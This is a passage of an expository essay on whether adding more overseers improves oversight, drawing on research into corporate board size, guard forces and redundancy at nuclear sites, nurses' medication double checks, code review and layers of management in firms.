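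Larger companies had larger boards, and companies with more opportunities to grow had smaller ones. Boards grew after mergers, then partly shrank again. In Lehn and colleagues' examples from 2007, Wal-Mart, with 1.9 million employees, had 15 directors, while Cost-U-Less, a retailer with 600, had six. The biotechnology company Genentech had seven directors and the manufacturer Honeywell had 12, although investors valued Genentech more highly. Lehn and colleagues suggest that a fast-changing company needs a board that can decide quickly, and that its directors need a strong incentive to monitor because its managers are harder to assess.

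After accounting for these influences on board size, Lehn and colleagues found no robust relationship between size and performance. This weakens the case for a universal limit, but it is not strong evidence that size never matters, because a study of only 82 companies could have missed a moderate effect. The sample also included only companies that lasted 65 years, which excluded those that failed, perhaps partly because of their boards.

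Lehn and colleagues recount that Coles, Daniel and Naveen compared companies' market values with their board sizes and concluded that some types of company were likely to benefit from more directors. The negative relationship between board size and market value did not hold for companies with complex operations, which plausibly need advice on more subjects. But this comparison has the same weakness as Yermack's, because companies choose their own boards.

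### The CEO's children

To measure the effect of an additional director, researchers need something that changes board size without otherwise affecting profits. *The Causal Effect of Board Size* (Bennedsen, Kongsted and Nielsen, 2006) uses the number of adult children the CEO has. Many small companies put the owner's relatives on the board, so CEOs with more adult children tend to have larger boards. If the number of adult children affects profits only through the board, comparing companies whose CEOs have more or fewer of them shows the effect of board size on profits.

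A study of 6,850 privately held Danish companies, which had an average of 3.7 directors, found that larger boards had a small negative effect on company performance overall. The effect came entirely from the minority of companies with six or more directors. Among boards of three to five, size had no effect.

Bennedsen and colleagues reproduced the basic Finnish results with their own data and attributed the large Finnish estimate to the way Eisenberg and colleagues had separated cause from effect. Eisenberg and colleagues had assumed that belonging to a group of companies affects the size of a company's board but not its profits. Other research suggests that companies in such groups perform worse.

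The Danish method has its own weakness, because the additional directors it measures are largely the CEO's relatives, who may be reluctant to challenge a parent. A sixth director from outside the family might do better. Large families could also affect profits in other ways, such as by supplying future managers, although Bennedsen and colleagues found little sign of this.

### Board sizes set by German law

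German law makes it possible to test the effect of board size in much larger companies. These companies have a management board, which runs the company, and a separate supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Since 1976, the law has required the supervisory board to have at least 12 members in companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany, 16 in those with up to 20,000, and 20 in those with more.

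*Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) compares companies on either side of the 10,000-employee threshold between 1987 and 2016. Apart from board size, a company with 10,100 employees should closely resemble one with 9,900. The main sample had 67 companies with 7,500 to 12,500 German employees. The median board had 12 members below the threshold and 16 above it.

Return on assets was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points lower just above the threshold, against an average of about 7%. Tobin's Q was lower by about 0.2, against an average of 1.35. Jenter and colleagues repeated the comparison of returns at eight other employee numbers where the law requires no change, and found no significant drop at any of them. They also found no sign that companies limited their German workforce to avoid the larger board.

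Some companies below the threshold already have 16 directors by choice, and some above it are slow to adjust. Allowing for this, Jenter and colleagues estimate from a wider sample that a board of at least 16 lowers return on assets by 4.9 to 6.2 percentage points, though they warn against relying on the exact figures.

Jenter and colleagues' second test compared 38 companies that had more than 10,000 employees in 1975, just before the law passed, with 38 smaller ones. The median board grew from 13 members to 20 in the larger companies and from 9 to 12 in the smaller ones. Return on assets, which they had to calculate here from profit after interest and tax, fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points in the larger companies relative to the smaller ones. The drop was no smaller when they compared companies of similar size, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of larger companies having worse luck around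 1980.

The effects are almost too large to believe, since the average return in the second test was only about 2% and the larger boards would have cost these companies most of their profits. Small samples can easily exaggerate an effect. When Jenter and colleagues followed individual companies as they crossed the threshold, the drop was only 1.2 to 1.5 points and not statistically significant. They interpret this as a sign of lasting harm from large boards rather than disruption from adding directors, because the gap was wider among companies that had not crossed recently. But following the same company over time rules out many differences between companies as explanations, so the weaker result is also a reason to doubt the larger ones.

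Shareholders elect two of the four additional directors and employees elect the other two, so the four are not all the same kind of overseer. Each side still has half the seats, and the law requires no additional union representatives. Even so, the result might not apply to a company whose shareholders choose the whole board.

### Caution, delay or poor scrutiny

Large boards might make companies safer without making them more profitable. Lehn and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng that companies with larger boards have less variable performance. One possible reason is that a larger board catches more of the reckless plans. Another is that it takes longer to agree and settles on a compromise, which makes both big successes and big failures less common.

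Eisenberg and colleagues suggest a third reason. Larger boards tend to have a higher proportion of outside directors, who usually own very little of the company. These directors gain little if a project succeeds, but their reputations suffer if it fails, so they may reject risky projects that would be good for shareholders. Lehn and colleagues offer an explanation in which companies in volatile markets choose small boards so that they can act quickly, and board size itself has no effect on performance.

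Better monitoring should block mainly bad plans and raise average profits, while slowness or timidity should block good plans as well. The German companies show little sign of better monitoring, slowness or timidity. Those just above the threshold made about as many acquisitions as those just below it and grew about as fast, so their larger boards do not seem to have held them back. But their share prices did 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points worse in the days around an acquisition announcement, and their profit margins were lower. The larger boards seem to have approved worse deals and controlled costs less well, which suggests poor scrutiny or poor advice.

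Yermack found that smaller boards dismissed CEOs more often, but Jenter and colleagues found no clear difference between larger and smaller boards in dismissals or executive pay. Their data on both were sparse, so they may have missed a difference.

### Too large for what

The two studies that best account for companies choosing their own board size suggest that a board can be too large, but they don't support a common limit. Harm appears from six directors in small Danish companies and between 12 and 16 in large German ones, though Yermack's curve was almost flat over the German range. A limit of eight or ten for every company would be a guess. For boards of three to five, the Danish result gives no reason to think that removing a director would help.

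Companies behave as if large boards were a burden. Jenter and colleagues note that the average US board has shrunk from 11 members to nine since the 1950s, even though companies have become much larger. When several countries introduced quotas for women on boards, most companies replaced men with women even though they could have added seats.

The best board size may also depend on the company's goal. *Boards of Directors That Transform* (Ochaita-Gonzalez, Zuñiga-Vicente and colleagues, 2025) recommends boards of moderate size for companies that want good environmental and social ratings. Those ratings do not measure how well directors monitor managers, and profits measure it only indirectly, because a company can have a bad year even when its board catches every serious fault.

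None of this shows that coordination problems caused the harm. Jenter and colleagues reasoned that a large shareholder could reduce disagreements by choosing compatible directors, which should protect the company from the drawbacks of a large board. The German results fit this reasoning but were too imprecise to rule out chance. The directors companies added after crossing the threshold were also somewhat busier and less experienced than their colleagues, though this difference could be chance too. If it is real, part of the harm came from the added directors having less time and experience, and better-run meetings would not have prevented it.

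## Guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. The idea resembles redundancy in engineering, where spare parts take over when something breaks. Redundancy has made aircraft very safe, but in some designs an extra part makes the whole system less reliable.

### Why engineers duplicate parts

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with separate brake circuits. If each circuit independently has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is one in 100 with two circuits and one in 1,000 with three. The same arithmetic applies to the clerk's supervisors.

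In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government. He described a flight that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that a little more duplication adds a lot more reliability, and that an organisation with the bare minimum of parts cannot detect its own errors, whereas reformers usually treated overlap between public bodies as waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives a later example. The US Defense Department was paying an average of over $400 million for a rocket launch, and learned that a launch could cost under $100 million only after SpaceX built a competing rocket.

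Bendor's arithmetic fails if something can disable every circuit at once. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1%. Two circuits then fail together 1.1% of the time, three 0.2% and four 0.11%, and no number of circuits can bring the figure below 0.1%. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines in 1982 after flying into volcanic ash. In 1996 the same software fault shut down both the guidance computer of an Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup. Engineers can make backups that differ from each other, but experiments suggest this helps less than full independence would.

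Ash and shared software cause correlated errors, like the ones that make a panel of nine experts worth only a few independent ones. These errors limit what an extra part can contribute, but they don't make it harmful. A part becomes harmful when its failure can destroy the others. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes these cascading failures from failures with a common external cause.

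Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two, 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four. Boeing used more realistic numbers for its 777 and also concluded that two engines were safer than four.

### Sagan's warning

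In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could backfire through common-mode failure, social shirking or overcompensation. He did not conclude that sites should avoid hiring more guards.

A common-mode failure is a single fault that makes every component fail. One of Sagan's examples is an exploding engine. In a guard force, it would be a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and a larger force is more likely to include one. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from an earlier book by Sagan. The US Air Force kept a bomber flying over its radar base at Thule in Greenland so the crew could check whether an attack had destroyed the base if it stopped reporting. The bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the base, commanders would have lost both sources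 of information at once and might have assumed a nuclear attack.

Guards sometimes attack what they protect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* discusses Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister whose bodyguards killed her in 1984 after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Her security unit had kept Sikh bodyguards on after the crackdown. The danger came from the choice of guards, though, rather than their number.

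Social shirking is Sagan's term for free-riding. Engineers' formulas leave it out because a spare engine, unlike a guard, cannot slack off when others share the work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but he has no smaller group of reviewers for comparison. The spacecraft apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it.

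Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out when shirking is bad enough to make extra guards harmful. In the model, each guard chooses how carefully to watch, and all of them suffer if a fault gets through. Extra guards help if each further halving of a guard's chance of missing something takes more effort than the last, and do harm if it takes less. The same condition applies in Harris and Raviv's model of boards.

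Overcompensation means taking more risks because one feels protected. Sagan cites research finding that safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 when two rubber seals failed in cold weather. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had first wanted to postpone the launch, but changed their minds after an official reminded them that a second seal would hold if the first one leaked.

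The managers' testimony supports this account, but other explanations compete with it. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept abnormal risks as normal. The seals' failures were also correlated, because the cold stiffened both seals.

### When one guard in a hundred is disloyal

Suppose each loyal guard independently has a chance p of detecting an intruder, and each guard has a small chance q of being disloyal. One disloyal guard is enough to defeat the whole force. The site is then safe only if every guard is loyal and at least one detects the intruder, which has the probability

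S(n) = (1 − q)^n × D(n),

where D(n) is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as before. The n-th guard makes the site safer as long as

D(n) − D(n − 1) > q × D(n).

The left side is the detection another guard adds, and the right side is the chance q that she is disloyal, multiplied by the protection she would then ruin. As the force grows, the left side shrinks towards zero and the right side rises towards q, so if q is above zero, adding another guard eventually does harm.

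The table shows the chance that the site is safe when p is 0.5.

| Guards | All loyal | 1 in 1,000 disloyal | 1 in 100 disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 87.2% | 84.9% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 92.7% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 81.8% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 95.1% | 60.5% |

If one guard in 100 is disloyal, the best number of guards is six. A seventh would raise the chance of detection by about 0.8 percentage points, but the risk that this guard is disloyal would lower it by about 1 point. If one in 1,000 is disloyal, the best number is nine, so screening that makes disloyalty ten times rarer justifies only three more guards.

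None of this loss is a coordination cost, because the guards in the model never interact. They also never shirk, and their misses are independent.

The chance q also depends on the time period. Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* reports Sagan's view that insider threats are unlikely on any given day but likely over time. If each guard has a one-in-10,000 chance of turning disloyal in a year, a force of 100 has a 1% chance of at least one disloyal guard in a year and an 18% chance over 20 years.

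The model leaves out the ways guards check each other. Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. Suppose 20 guards work in ten pairs, and a disloyal guard can do harm only if her partner is disloyal too. If one guard in 100 is disloyal, the site has a 99.9% chance of being safe, compared with 81.8% without the rule. Coordination here removes most of the risk from disloyal guards, although the calculation assumes that partners turn disloyal independently, which would be doubtful for two friends who applied together.

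### Bunn's four curves

Bunn mainly objects that nobody knows how strong the effects are. To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* repeats these figures as research findings about witnesses to crimes, but Bunn treats them as assumptions and replaces them with three alternatives.

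In two of the alternatives, each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fixed factor, 0.85 in one and 0.95 in the other. In the last, a lone guard is 10% effective, and each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten guards, and by 0.95 after that. Putting each guard's effectiveness into D(n) gives the following results for the whole force.

| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each | Rising, then falling |
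|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Effectiveness peaks at two guards in the first column and five in the second. In the other two columns, extra guards eventually stop helping but do no visible harm at these sizes. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible than subtraction, because many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't believe that a sixth guard makes the force useless. But the same objection applies to his 0.85 version, in which a force of 30 would be only 18% effective.

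Guards might be more effective in larger groups because they feel less outnumbered. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some US plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they had no hope of winning. A stronger force might stay and fight. Bunn also adds to Sagan's list of dangers, warning that plants that expand in a hurry may overwork their existing guards or skimp on background checks. Interviews suggested that some plants had done so after 2001. Careless checks would raise q for every new guard, so the speed of hiring could matter as much as the number of guards hired.

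Real attacks are too rare to show whether adding guards improves security. But US sites hold mock attacks with harmless weapons, and Bunn suggests comparing the results of forces of different sizes. Shirking would be hard to observe this way, because guards know when a test is taking place.

### A simulated guard force

Because no such data were available, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's hypotheses by simulation in *How a System Backfires*. In the simulation, two facilities need ten guards but start with eight. Managers hire more whenever security seems too low, though their perception lags by months, and the budget covers about 60 guards. Without other effects in the model, security rises to the target and stays there.

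Hiring more guards backfired when some of them could be infiltrators. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers could properly supervise only ten guards, and that infiltrators make the attackers stronger. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target, and managers responded by hiring even more guards. This result depends largely on the assumptions, under which the chance that a guard is an infiltrator rises twentyfold as the force grows from ten to twelve. That increase is enough to more than double the attackers' strength. When managers expanded supervision along with the force, security reached the target.

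In the simulation, shirking alone only made security more expensive. Each guard's effectiveness fell to 70% when the force was a fifth larger than necessary, and to 55% when it was at least twice as large. If ten guards are needed, twelve do the work of 8.4 fully effective ones, so adding the extra two reduces security. Managers who keep hiring get back to the original level of security with about 17 guards. This works only because effectiveness stops falling at 55%. In Sagan's own example it falls to zero, and no amount of hiring would help. Shirking also made infiltration worse in the simulation, because managers hired more guards to make up for the lost effort.

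Overcompensation alone didn't backfire either. Managers who felt secure opened more facilities, and the guard force grew to match. But the force eventually became too large for managers to supervise, even when the attackers were weak to begin with.

### When duplication is worth having

Some of the disagreement comes from using "redundancy" for different arrangements. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy*, reserve "true redundancy" for identical units of which only the best result counts, such as parallel communication lines. When every unit's output counts, as with additional tank divisions, they call the arrangement expanded capacity. Guards watching for an intruder are close to true redundancy because one alarm is enough, while guards fighting off an attack are expanded capacity because one guard may not be able to do it alone.

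This may be why Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, found Sagan's concept of redundancy of little relevance to nuclear sites. It also supports Bunn's point that effectiveness depends on the size of the threat. Adding guards can still bring a large benefit against a large threat after the benefit has leveled off for a small one. For example, a guard who adds almost nothing against three attackers may be essential against ten.

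The case for duplicating work across public agencies depends partly on the agencies' goals. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a politician who decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and agencies that choose their own policies and effort. Duplication can help her if the agencies' goals differ from hers. It helps less if even one agency has goals close to hers, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each can leave the work to the others. She may not need duplication if she can take the task away from an agency that does it badly.

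Some of the burden of duplication, which Landau expected to be manageable, falls on the people under oversight. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that contractors spent more on regulatory compliance where public bodies overlapped more.

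## Second checks by nurses and code reviewers

Hospitals and software companies offer better data on extra checkers than nuclear sites do. Nurses give thousands of doses a day and programmers submit thousands of changes, whereas attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to show how much an extra guard helps. In both fields the choice is usually between one checker and two, or between two and three. Groups this small should lose little time to coordination, so if a second checker adds less than the detection formula predicts, slacking and shared blind spots are more likely causes.

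### What makes a second check independent

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it, at least for high-risk drugs such as opioids. In an independent double check, each nurse separately compares the medicine with the prescription, works out the dose and looks at what is in the syringe, without telling the other what to expect.

In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is 4 mg of morphine", and the second looks for 4 mg. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) define a check as a comparison of information from at least two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. A nurse who compares the syringe with her colleague's words has two sources, but if her colleague misread the prescription, both contain the same mistake, so their conversation makes the nurses' errors correlated.

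### Double checks on children's wards

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that nurses should decide for themselves when a medicine needs a second check. Part of her evidence is an observational study her team published in 2021. Observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records.

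Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but nurses did one for only 36, or 1%. They gave 92.5% of the doses after a primed check and the rest after an incomplete check or none. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without one. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except mistakes in timing.

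Independent checks were too rare to analyse separately, so these figures are almost entirely about primed checks. They don't rule out a moderate benefit from primed checks, because only 231 doses lacked a complete check and, after adjustment, the odds of an error could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher with a second nurse.

For lower-risk medicines, where the second check was optional, nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with it and 37 without. Nurses may know when a check will help, but those who asked for one may also have been more careful to begin with.

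### Planted errors

Simulations measure detection more directly, because the experimenters know where the errors are. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a simulated patient either a drug that required a second check or one that didn't. Each pair encountered two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug.

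Westbrook's team later ran a larger simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and 640 opportunities to detect an error. Every nurse worked under both arrangements, and this time the researchers made sure that the double checks were independent.

The table compares the results with the detection formula's prediction for two independent checkers, each as good as a single nurse.

| Errors | Caught with a single check | Predicted for a double check | Caught with a double check |
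|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospitals, all nurses | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Children's hospitals, experienced nurses | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Children's hospitals, under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong dose | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong drug | 54% | 79% | 100% |

In the larger trial, adding a second nurse raised the share of errors caught by 11 percentage points, about half the 22 points expected if the two nurses missed errors independently. Single nurses missed about 34% of errors, and pairs missed 22%. Experienced nurses came much closer to the expected gain. Less experienced nurses caught fewer errors in pairs than alone, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

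The pairs in the smaller trial did better than would be expected from two independent checks, but teamwork probably doesn't explain this. The double-checked drug was insulin and the other was midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be warier of insulin regardless of the rules. Two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose, and with only 21 pairs in one group and 22 in the other, the difference between the groups on that error is also compatible with no benefit from double-checking.

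### Slacking or shared mistakes

Westbrook writes that nurses in the larger trial were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This figure must describe individual nurses, since the pairs together caught more than single nurses did. If slacking made both nurses in a pair 10% less likely to detect errors, each would catch about 60% of them, and two independent nurses would catch 84% between them. Slacking would then explain about 5 of the 11 points by which pairs fell short of the prediction. The other 6 would come mostly from correlated misses, such as when a mistake is hard for anyone to spot.

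The less experienced nurses slacked more. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair, so knowing a colleague would follow cut it by about a fifth. For these nurses, the second check roughly made up for the first nurse's reduced care. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the task and expected no individual feedback showed a similar drop, finding 25% fewer failures than people working alone.

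Contact between checkers can do further harm. Junior nurses may not correct a senior colleague, and in the trial by Douglass and colleagues, some second nurses wrongly reassured a partner who had doubts, or hurried her. This coordination cost is a loss of accuracy rather than time. Independent checks avoid at least some of it, but nurses in the larger trial overwhelmingly said such checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

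### Results from hospitals

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little good evidence to conclude that double checks work. They rated three as good, and only two of those compared errors with and without a second check. One was the small insulin trial. The other followed 122 patients in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check, but it did not randomise which doses got one.

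The largest trial in the review, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses over 46 weeks on three Australian geriatric wards. Two wards switched between single and double checks. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, so the second nurse prevented 29% of errors, close to the one-third in the later simulation. However, the error counts relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and errors fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because staff knew that researchers were counting.

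Nurses also skip parts of the check. In one children's hospital that Koyama and colleagues describe, a second nurse repeated the dose calculation only 30% of the time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague among the reasons for poor compliance, and warns that a signed record doesn't prove that anyone checked independently. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that were still correctable at the double check reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the faulty step but didn't notice the error.

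### What the second nurse costs

A second check on the Sydney wards took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 nursing hours a day, which cost A$2.7 million a year. Most of that money pays for the second nurse's work, like the fee for each usability evaluator. Finding and interrupting a free colleague are coordination costs in the strict sense, but the observers did not time the search.

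If optional checks prevented the 8 errors per 100 doses by which the two groups differed, each prevented error would take 80 minutes of a second nurse's time. By one estimate, double checks on geriatric wards take 17 nursing hours per 1,000 doses. Double checks prevented 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses in the trial on geriatric wards, so at that rate each prevented error would take about 20 nursing hours.

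Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that 1% to 4% of medication errors cause actual harm. On that basis, preventing one harmful error would take 33 to 133 hours using the first figure and 500 to 2,000 using the second. The second range is probably much too high, because staff on the geriatric wards must have missed many errors. They recorded about three per 1,000 doses, while the Sydney observers saw hundreds. Neither calculation gives extra weight to rare fatal errors, which are the main reason for double-checking the most dangerous drugs.

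Improving one person's check can take fewer resources than adding more checkers. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* summarises an experiment in which a second nurse used a checklist to catch medicines meant for a different patient. The nurse caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included a prompt to verify the patient's identity. It would take ten nurses working independently with the ordinary checklist to match one with the prompt. Bar codes may help too. In a study of 12 rural hospitals, nine of ten errors reached the patient despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 after a single check and four of 12 with bar-code scanning. These samples are very small, and the types of error may have differed between groups.

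Some hospitals are trying to do without a second nurse's check. Westbrook reports that a US children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay among 4,417 children over 40 months. Deaths and length of stay are insensitive measures of errors, because so few errors cause harm. In Britain, *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) describes a feasibility study of dropping double checks that hospitals consider unnecessary.

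### Two reviewers for most code

In code review, a programmer submits a change and at least one colleague reads it before it is added to the shared code. Companies with very different products have settled on similar numbers of reviewers. In projects at Microsoft, AMD and Google between 2008 and 2013, the median change had two. Microsoft's programmers typically invited three or four reviewers, and two took part. When more than two took part, they left only slightly more comments, and the number of revisions did not increase.

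Experiments with formal inspections, in which reviewers prepare separately and then meet, had similar results. At the telecoms company Lucent, two reviewers found as many defects as four. If two reviewers caught 75% of the defects, four independent ones should have caught 94%. Porter and colleagues, who ran the Lucent experiments, found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of the number of defects found and that changes to the procedure hardly mattered, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020).

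Where two reviewers are the norm, a third might still find faults, but finding them may not be worth her time. Reviews also have benefits besides catching faults. The median developer on Google's Chrome operating system had changed 24 files but knew 43, counting those she had reviewed. An extra reviewer might therefore be worth having for what she learns.

### Risky changes attract reviewers

Studies that compare reviewer numbers with later bugs seem to contradict each other. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), one group of researchers found that reviews with few reviewers were more likely to miss bugs. Another found that files with security vulnerabilities tended to have more reviewers, though these reviewers had less security experience.

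The second finding could easily appear even if every reviewer helped. Suppose 2% of a company's routine changes contain a bug, and a single reviewer catches half of the bugs. The company then ships a bug in 1% of its routine changes. Suppose 20% of its risky changes contain a bug, and three independent reviewers catch 87.5% of the bugs. The company then ships a bug in 2.5% of its risky changes, so code with three reviewers looks two and a half times as bad as code with one. But with a single reviewer, it would have shipped a bug in 10% of its risky changes.

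At Microsoft, authors and reviewers sometimes invited more people after a first round because a change looked dangerous. The bias can also run in the other direction, since a team with a long queue of unread changes may have both fewer reviewers and less time for each change. Long queues were associated with more missed bugs in the research covered by the literature review.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) avoids part of the problem by comparing reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one, all from the Chromium OS project. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file were more likely to catch the defect, but general reviewing experience didn't help. The odds of catching it fell by about a quarter for each additional directory that the change touched. Reviews with more comments on a file were also more likely to miss the defect. The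 more likely explanation is that difficult code leads to more discussion and makes defects harder to find, though the discussion could also have distracted the reviewers.

### One name on the list

Randomised trials avoid this kind of confounding. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports one at Meta, where a change can go into production once a single reviewer accepts it. Programmers there often assign a change to a whole team, and each member may leave it to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

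The trial covered 12,500 programmers. For half of them, whenever they assigned a review only to a team, the software also named one person, chosen at random from the three best candidates. Changes in this group spent 11.6% less time in review. Reviewers spent about as long reading each change, so they don't seem to have rushed. Changes that already had a named reviewer did not wait longer.

The company achieved this improvement without changing the team's size, which suggests that much of the delay came from unclear responsibility. But Rigby and colleagues measured speed, not missed bugs. A similar trial could randomly assign one, two or three named reviewers and count the bugs that users later find. This would show whether extra reviewers reduce missed bugs, which the observational studies cannot establish.

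### More reviewers, more false alarms

Software companies can now add automated reviewers much more cheaply than human ones. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), researchers increased the number of AI reviewers from one to three and had another AI merge their comments. Three reviewers found more of the key bugs but also raised more false alarms. Performance on the researchers' combined measures improved significantly only after they added a validator, an AI step that refined the merged comments.

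Each added reviewer can raise false alarms, just as each added committee member can block a good project. The median code inspection at Lucent produced four false defects and three real ones. A programmer has to read each complaint before dismissing it, so an extra reviewer can take up more time than she saves, even if she finds a few more bugs.

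## Layers of supervisors in a firm

Two or three code reviewers can easily keep each other informed, but a large firm can't work that way. If 111 people all had to talk to each other, there would be 6,105 pairs. Firms usually arrange people in a tree instead, where each person below the top reports to one supervisor. If a manager oversees ten supervisors, who each oversee ten workers, the 111 people need only 110 links.

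The tree spreads those links unevenly. If each link takes 1% of a person's time, a worker loses 1%, the top manager 10%, and a supervisor, who has a boss as well as ten workers, 11%. In the flat group, each person's links would take 110% of their time.

The drawback of the tree is that messages have to pass through other people. A worker's report takes two steps to reach the top, and at each step someone can garble it or leave something out. This is a coordination cost in the strict sense. Supervisors may also slack, which is an incentive problem. Economists disagree about whether either problem limits how large a firm can grow.

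### What survives each layer

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that losses between layers limit firm size. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is 0.9 at every step down the hierarchy, about 0.66 of the top manager's intentions are carried out after four steps.

His evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people copied it in turn. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes a 2014 article which found that longer chains produced more errors in virtually every experiment of this kind. But a manager can ask about an unclear report or go and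 look for herself, so these experiments are a poor guide to how much a firm loses per layer.

Williamson also pointed out that a top manager who is already fully occupied can learn about new parts of the firm only by learning less about the old ones. Both losses occur even if everyone in the firm shares her goals.

To see why they would limit the firm's size, let s be the span of control (the number of people each manager supervises), L the number of levels and a the control at each step. The bottom level has s^(L − 1) workers. If a worker who did exactly what the top manager intended would produce output worth P, the firm's revenue is

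P × (as)^(L − 1).

Suppose workers earn w and each level earns β times as much as the one below. Spread over the workers, the total wage bill comes to w(1 + β/s + (β/s)² + …) each, which approaches ws/(s − β) as levels are added. Revenue per worker is P × a^(L − 1), which shrinks towards zero. Since each worker costs at least w, a firm that keeps adding levels eventually loses money on every worker. Profit is highest at about the point where

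a^(L − 1) = (w/P) × s/(s − β) × ln s / ln(as).

An example firm has a span of ten and control of 0.9. A worker earns 100 a day and could produce 200, and pay doubles with each level up. The right side is then 0.655, almost equal to the 0.656 left after four steps. The table shows the daily profit at each size. The last column shows the profit if a tenth of output is instead lost only once, however many levels there are.

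| Levels | Workers | Intent that reaches the workers | Profit if the loss compounds | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90% | 600 | 600 |
| 3 | 100 | 81% | 3,800 | 5,600 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 73% | 21,000 | 55,200 |
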